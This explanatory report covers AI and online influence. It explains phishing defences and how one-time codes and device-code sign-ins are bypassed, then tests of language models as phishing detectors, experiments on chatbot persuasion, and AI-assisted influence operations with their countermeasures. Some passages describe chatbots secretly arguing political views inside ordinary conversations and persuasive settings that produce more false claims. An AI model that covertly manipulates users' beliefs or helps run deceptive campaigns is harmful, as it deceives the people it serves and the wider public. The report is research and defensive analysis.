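Payment checks matter because some of the costliest fraud involves no malware. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a business mailbox, often to redirect a payment. Microsoft found that such compromise made up 2% of the threats it observed but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, compared with 16% for ransomware. An employee who gets new bank details can confirm them by calling the supplier on a number already on file. Limiting privileges also helps, for example by requiring two people to approve a large transfer.

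Sender reputation is the weakest of these defences against an organised attacker. It is still useful, and volunteers in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues cited the sender more often than any other reason for suspicion. But GTG-20006 had automated domain registration, which makes it easier to replace a domain once filters block it.

None of this does much to protect victims of dating scams, who sign in to their own bank and choose to send the money. Stopping those scams depends more on the companies that carry the ads, host the accounts and process the payments.

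### Why one-time codes and sign-in approvals can fail

Many services use multifactor sign-in, which requires a second check, such as a one-time code or a tap on a phone, as well as a password. Microsoft reports that it reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. That figure is weak evidence of protection against phishing, because more than 97% of the attacks on accounts that Microsoft recorded between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords, which almost any second check would stop. A defence that stopped all of those but let through a third of the other attacks would still block about 99% overall.

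A one-time code works for whoever enters it in time. An attacker can set up a fake login page that relays everything the victim types, including the code, to the real site. The real site then opens a session, which the attacker takes over. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that used the same method on identity checks. Victims completed a genuine verification through a lookalike site, and the group captured their documents and the verified session.

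Confirming sign-ins on a phone fails as a defence if the user approves one that the attacker started. The user may mistake it for their own, or a caller posing as technical support may persuade them to accept it.

Device code phishing, GTG-20006's main way into accounts, abuses a login method meant for devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. Normally the television shows a short code, and its owner enters it on a phone or computer to connect the account. In the attack, the code comes from a sign-in the attacker started. The victim enters it on what may be the provider's genuine page, and the attacker's device gets access without the password.

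Device code phishing can defeat even a passkey, because the victim is signing in to the real site. Organisations can prevent it by turning off device codes for accounts that don't need them. The technique seems to be spreading quickly. Of the device code phishing Microsoft saw in the year to June 2025, 93% came in the second half.

### Language models as phishing detectors

Language models can also read incoming mail and flag suspicious messages. Heiding and colleagues first tried this in 2024 with five models and 20 emails, five of which were legitimate. The models did better when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked about its intention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified every email correctly when asked about suspicion.

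In a larger test, the same model flagged 353 of 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones. The published paper by Heiding and colleagues reports this as zero false positives across 381 emails, but only the 18 legitimate emails could have produced a false positive. When there are no false alarms among $n$ emails, the 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate runs from zero to

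$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{18 + 1.96^2} \approx 18\%$$

This uncertainty matters because most mail is legitimate. If a share $p$ of incoming mail is phishing, and the detector flags a share $r$ of phishing and a share $f$ of legitimate mail, then the share of flagged emails that really are phishing is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose that 1% of incoming mail is phishing and the detector catches 97.25% of it:

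| False alarm rate | Share of flagged emails that are phishing | Chance of no false alarms in 18 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 9% | 15% |

The test can't reliably distinguish a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate from one with a 10% rate. The first could reasonably quarantine emails without asking anyone, while people would soon learn to ignore the second.

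The detection rate is also less general than it looks. The researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails from one prompt template, and 101 of those came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the detector. Human experts wrote only nine. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 53 emails from public phishing databases may have been in the models' training data. A more convincing test would combine thousands of ordinary work emails, including unexpected but genuine invitations and payment requests, with phishing from attackers trying to evade the detector. Such attackers could also try prompt injection, because the detector has to read whatever they write.

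## Whether text written by language models changes minds

A phishing email succeeds if its reader takes a single action, but propaganda has to change people's opinions. When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, the participants' views typically move by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and recent models are more persuasive than skilled human debaters. When a chatbot brought up a political topic in passing during everyday use, it had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

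### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen treatment group then reads a persuasive message or talks to a persuasive chatbot, while a control group does something unrelated. Both groups rate the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their average ratings:

$$\text{effect} = \bar Y_{\text{treatment}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}}$$

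Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the treatment group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the control group shows that ratings would have risen by 2 anyway.

An effect of 9 points is an average change, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 9 points, or 30% of people could have moved by 30 points while the rest didn't move. A person can also move a long way, such as from 20 to 40, and still disagree.

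### From fixed messages to conversation

In the early experiments, people read text written by a model. Goldstein and colleagues tested AI-generated propaganda in 2024 with a model based on GPT-3, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) lists several other studies that used now outdated models. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Those who read a model's messages changed their attitudes more than the other participants did, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

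Current chatbots can also answer objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of this. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid.

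A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% more. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved opinions 52% more than a message did. Studies of fixed messages therefore underestimate how much a chatbot can change opinions, if people are willing to talk to it.

### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to see which changes mattered most:

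| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

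Post-training, the training done after pre-training, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

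According to the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of this size privately, but would first need data on what changes people's minds.

The models spanned more than four orders of magnitude in computing power, and each tenfold increase added 1.6 points, for a total of more than 6 points. Post-training mattered more than model size only in the sense that another tenfold increase in computing power would be very expensive and would add less than half of what OpenAI gained by changing GPT-4o's post-training.

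### Information density

Instructing the model to use facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, or 27%, and worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested.

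That is a correlation, and a model that makes more claims may also differ in other ways. A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a causal test by forcing chatbots to write at the length and speed of human debaters. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were dropped about twice as far as their ratings of how enjoyable the chat was. The restriction also made the replies shorter and slower, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

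Results from newer models complicate the explanation. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the same instruction to provide information was no more persuasive overall than a plain instruction to persuade. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 raised the share of people holding the position it argued for by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 points with the information instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more persuasive with the information instruction. Chen and colleagues also used a model to rate 4,790 conversations. Persuasion was strongly linked to suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, but had no clear link to heavy use of sources and numbers.

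These ratings also show only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative mainly to people who already seem convinced. Such selection is less likely to explain the drop for GPT models, because Chen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random. Information density seems important to persuasion, but telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

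### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Claims made under the most persuasive settings were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

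David Rand, an author of the study, told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot making many claims eventually runs out of accurate ones. On this account, the errors result from the number of claims and don't themselves persuade. The experiments support this, because when the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

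Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained identically, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't universal. But someone who cares only about persuasion has little reason to avoid errors. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A model with those settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation. Nearly seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

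In the 2026 experiments with debaters, participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Nature* published a companion study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in the same week. In late summer 2024, they asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then had each talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the two. They repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections.

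Americans who talked to a chatbot arguing for the opposing candidate moved towards that candidate by roughly 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Press reports disagree about which voters moved more. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a larger shift among Harris voters, while Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a larger shift among Trump supporters. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and it was also in double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

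How familiar people were with the topic probably explains much of this pattern. Most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, while few voters probably had firm views on psychedelics policy. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

According to Rand, about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants and about one in 25 Americans changed how they said they would vote when surveyed a few minutes after the conversation. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that figure is for votes in real campaigns, not survey answers.

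The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Rand thinks the models were reproducing a pattern in their training data.

### Newer models against human persuaders

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who had strong reasons to try hard. Everyone but the ordinary online workers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

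| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a tournament among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched only the chatbots that had to write at human length and speed. All of this took place in text, where writing fast is a large advantage, while the canvassers normally work face to face.

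Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The settings that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of the eight instructions, the one to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots were mainly mobilising supporters. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing, but the first experiment had only 15 conditions. Its correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about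 −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link is still possible.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained among the American voters. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their debater experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

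An effect that lasts for months is hard to dismiss as participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But a single conversation several months before an election would have little effect on the vote, so a campaign would have to reach people close to election day or repeatedly.

### What happens when nobody has to listen

All of these experiments paid people to take part, and participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. Outside an experiment, most people ignore political messages. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that mass influence in general depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how much it affects each of them.

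In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

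Velez and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a result only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

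Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Four in ten users in the stealth group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. The experiment raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect on the people it reached:

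$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

If the stealth arguments had persuaded the people they reached as well as the open conversation did, the overall effect would have been about 0.18. Limited exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and weaker persuasion of the people reached reduced it by a further factor of about five. The stealth arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many were also made weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14, which suggests some fading, though these users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

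Users in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased.

The field experiment is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but it tests only one scenario, in which a company secretly changes the instructions of its own assistant. The researchers didn't train the model to persuade, and they told it to be restrained. They also covered only one issue, chosen because they expected views on it to be easy to change. A campaign that contacts voters openly would also have to get them to reply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen,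 Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of reaching people and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That is a moderate saving, and they thought chatbots would be hard to use on a large scale.

### Why tailoring helps phishing more than political argument

Personalised phishing sent by Czybik and colleagues got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing among university staff with a public profile. In the *Science* experiments, telling the chatbot about the participant added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of 5%. None of the several methods the researchers tried, including training on people's attitudes and demographics, added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive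 than a generic one.

The phishing figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, so the true gap is probably smaller than it appears. The remaining gap could have several causes.

In a phishing email, a correct job title or project suggests that the sender is genuine, and participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues often gave such details as a reason for trust. Knowing the reader's job does not, however, help a political writer show that a claim about the minimum wage is true. There is direct evidence for the explanation of phishing, while the explanation of political arguments is a plausible inference.

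Another explanation is that the same political arguments work on most people. Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers dispute whether they do, although most scholars think targeting works. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small personalisation effect as a sign that people respond alike. That is reasonable, but it uses the small effect as evidence for its own explanation.

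A chatbot also learns about people from their replies, so even a conversation without personal data is partly tailored to them. Such tailoring can't be the whole explanation, because Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from customising messages or from interaction.

Tailoring may help mainly by getting a message noticed. Paid political experiments can't detect this effect because every participant has to read the message. Outside an experiment, people might be more likely to read a political message that uses their name or town, even if its arguments are no more convincing. Attention doesn't fully explain the benefit in phishing, though, because the workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues had to read every email and still preferred the personalised ones.

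## Influence operations: how much they produce and how many people they reach

Influence operations are coordinated efforts to sway people while hiding who is responsible. Unlike persuasion experiments, where researchers supply the audience, these operations have to find their own. Language models have helped them produce more content, but most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people.

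The argument for alarm is a chain. Models make propaganda cheaper, so propagandists make more of it. More people then see it, some of them change their beliefs, and some of those go on to act differently, for instance by voting for another candidate. Roughly, the later steps multiply:

$$\text{people who act differently} = \text{items} \times \text{readers per item} \times \text{share persuaded} \times \text{share of those who act}$$

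An operation that doubles its output gains nothing if each item then gets half as many readers.

### Cheaper content, and more of it

Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election, had 400 employees and produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. By contrast, Anthropic found one person in rural Bangladesh using a program that called Claude to write fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total.

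The contrast exaggerates the saving. The IRA also posted over 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, about 43,000 a week, so the figure of 1,000 can't include everything its staff produced. But models take over work other than writing. Iranian propaganda offices used Claude to draft campaign plans and manuals that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a staffed office. Lower costs also bring in new sellers. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) many more firms can now offer influence as a service.

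The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian-linked operation. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the site's archive before the BBC exposed it. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state outlet RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. The date is clear because the copying stopped and some articles included stray notes from the model.

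After the switch to a language model, daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier months before the switch. Those months are the baseline because output had dropped just before the change. The increase is surprising, since copying articles already cost almost nothing. The model probably helped by making more articles usable. It could translate Russian reports and add a pro-Russian slant to neutral ones, and according to the leaked notes, it also scored articles for importance.

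Wack and colleagues had no comparison site, and they acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. Hamas also attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their measure doesn't quite show this. They estimated the share $p_i$ of each article that dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy:

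$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mix of topics becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, not the near doubling reported in the paper. Because the average is over individual articles, it shows that a typical article mixed more topics, not that the site as a whole covered more. The switch to more varied sources is better evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics.

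The extra articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, the researchers used ten articles on the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older set had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods. The first two steps of the argument therefore have decent support, at least for this site.

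### Why more content may not mean more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that demand and distribution, not production, limit the spread of misinformation. False stories were free and plentiful before language models, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them, and seeks them out because its members distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. People's attention is also finite, and reaching them still costs money.

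They add that AI can make reliable news more appealing too. To tip the balance, they say, the increase in misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose misinformation makes up a share $m$ of what people read and grows by a fraction $x$, while reliable content grows by a fraction $y$. Misinformation gains more readers only if

$$mx > (1-m)y, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{x}{y} > \frac{1-m}{m}$$

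The threshold is 19 if $m$ is 5%, and 99 if $m$ is 1%. This calculation is only about totals, and misinformation could do harm without gaining more readers than reliable news, for example by radicalising the few people who already read a lot of it.

The record of Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) supports sceptics of influence operations. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen its posts. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the IRA's 2016 content on that platform, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

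Producing a large volume of articles can still matter even if few people read most of them. The operators of the website DC Weekly planted more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among thousands of rewritten news articles, whose main purpose was probably to make the site look genuine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of the invented stories, which falsely claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

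The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compares six weakened democracies, including India, Nigeria and Turkey, and finds that the use of AI propaganda varied between them. Results from the United States may therefore be a poor guide to places with few independent news sources.

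### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who discover an operation usually can't survey its audience, so they need another way to compare cases. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed tracking how far an operation's message travels. A breakout happens when real users carry the message from the community where the operators planted it into a new one. The scale has six categories:

| Category | What happens | Example |
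|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon used hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
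| Three | It breaks out on several platforms but stays out of the mainstream media | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly carried a false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters called Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Leaks of emails that Russia had stolen led the head of the Democratic National Committee to resign |

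An operation can move up or down the scale over time. Nimmo warns that a higher category indicates greater potential impact but doesn't establish actual impact. The IRA reached Category Six in May 2016 by organising two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraging one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

### Ratings of recent operations

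AI companies now use the scale in their own reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans to blame data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. These are some of the ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2026:

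| Operation | Output | Category | Evidence of a real audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked campaigns | Comments and cartoons | One | Most posts got little or no engagement |
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | One | None found |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two | None found |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two | Little engagement |
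| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | None beyond the accounts that carried the videos |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily news and talking points | Four | FM broadcasts, and coverage by local outlets |

An Istanbul technology company sold the Malaysian platform as a commercial service. Its operators used census and electoral data to plan messages for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The software let them set how many fake views each target should get, and one request was for a million views. Its dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and the network existed partly to fake such figures.

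The Bangladeshi operation has a higher rating than the Malaysian one but was not clearly more successful. The operator turned the stories into videos meant for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic chose Category Three because matching videos appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but it found no sign that they reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. Nimmo's definition of Category Three also requires breakouts, so the evidence fits Category Two better. Even a correct Category Three rating would show only that the stories had spread, not that viewers believed them.

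OpenAI's rating has the opposite problem. The company says the data centre campaign posted on several platforms, which would normally make it Category Two, but rates it Category One on the grounds that it spanned a single platform. Such differences hardly matter when nobody reads the posts, but they make it risky to compare operations by category alone.

Operations that use existing media don't need to build an audience. Anthropic found four people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets, including Sputnik and RT. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who spread false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. Some of the text aired. But a matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views, and Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

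The scale also works badly for operations that aim at a few important people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral and is less useful for other kinds. In a case that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Such testimony could influence diplomats even if nobody shared it on social media.

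These cases may make AI propaganda look weaker than it is. Model providers often catch operations while they are still being set up, so some never had a chance to reach an audience. Providers also can't see what happens to the content once it leaves their service, and the most skilful operators may avoid detection. However, other evidence also suggests that AI propaganda is often weak. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika studied nine established operations and found that all of them had increased their use of AI, often with poor results.

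### Fake people who agree with each other

Schroeder and colleagues worry more about "swarms" of AI personas than about a flood of articles. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Such a swarm could fake a consensus. When a hundred strangers independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. If the accounts all have one owner, they provide no more evidence than the owner does, but readers can't see who owns them. Propagandists have long posted the same message from many accounts because people tend to believe claims they have heard before. Identical messages are easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*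 examines how AI could reword a message for each account.

The argument about demand applies less well to a swarm than to a fake news site, because people who never look for propaganda still read comments from others in their online communities. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reply that repetition stops working when people distrust the source. But a persistent persona is meant to earn trust before it makes political claims.

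Both sides accept that researchers found no effect of the IRA's Twitter campaign on opinions, but they disagree about what this implies for AI. Schroeder and colleagues point to the cost and slowness of human work, both of which AI can reduce. If the main obstacle was instead that few people were interested, cheaper labour won't help much. The operations exposed in 2026 support the second explanation, because they had plenty of cheap labour and still attracted few readers. They are only a partial test, since most used AI to produce posts in bulk rather than to hold conversations.

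The closest case to a swarm is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory. The agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitated his style and chatted with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. But people still reviewed the operation's content through a formal approval process, so it lacked the autonomy that the definition of a swarm requires. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms of swarms as conditional, which seems right given how little anyone has observed so far.

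### From readers to voters

Reaching people is still only part of the task. Chatbots changed views far less in everyday use than in openly persuasive conversations. Simon and Altay review field experiments on ordinary campaigning, which suggest that votes are harder still to change:

- A meta-analysis of 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.
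- An eight-month advertising campaign showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 ads each. It had small effects on turnout that the researchers could distinguish from zero.
- Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

These results are good reason to doubt that AI-written ads will swing a presidential election. They are weaker evidence about local races or referendums, where voters know less. A small effect on turnout could also decide a very close contest. And the results come from tests of ordinary political advertising, whereas a swarm of fake accounts would pretend to be the voter's neighbours.

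SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be shown only by comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise. No exposed AI operation has been shown to have influence by that standard. Investigators find these operations after they have started and have no comparison group, so investigators can rarely report more than how far the content spread.

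The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide good evidence of the use of AI in political ads, but not of its effect. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads worth over $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In the 2024 cycle, such ads were worth $50,000. The 2026 ads averaged more than $600,000 each, and because AI can make an ad cheaply, presumably almost all of that paid for airtime and placement.

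Foreign activity is harder to assess. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), published shortly before the vote, reported that all three countries were using AI for propaganda and that Russia had been the most aggressive around the midterms. Officials feared that foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns against the vote, but it wasn't clear that they were. On 20 October, a probably AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The Breakout Scale has no category for this way of reaching voters.

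### Countermeasures

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop influence operations completely. They aim to make large ones more expensive and easier to discover.

Platforms can look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Rewording posts hides only some signs of coordination. The French agency's network published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Its sites also shared hosting, and their owner had registered the domains within a ten-week period. Operators can space out their posts and pay for separate hosting, but that takes more effort. A stricter detector will also flag more innocent people, because real protest movements post in sudden bursts too.

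Detection works better when organisations share what they know. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. This cooperation has weakened in the United States. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency had each cut the offices that exchanged such information with companies. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes further weakening before the midterms, including in cooperation with the states. If few foreign operations are reported, this may be partly because fewer people are looking for them.

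Provenance marks record where content came from, for example through a digital signature on a photograph or a hidden pattern in a model's output. They can help a news organisation prove that its own video is genuine. They are much less useful for exposing propaganda, because propagandists want to remove them. Operators in Anthropic's cases deleted metadata and asked Claude to make its text sound less automated. Anyone can also retype a short post, so a missing mark is little evidence of where the post came from.

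Account verification, which requires proof that a real person owns each account, makes it much harder to create a thousand accounts. But millions of people have no official identification, and dissidents may be in danger if a platform knows their names. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest methods that confirm someone is a person without revealing who they are, along with small subscription fees. At $1 a month per account, the Malaysian network would pay only about $1,000 a month, which a client could easily cover, although a thousand separate payments would leave a trail. Verification can't stop operators from hijacking or buying real people's accounts.

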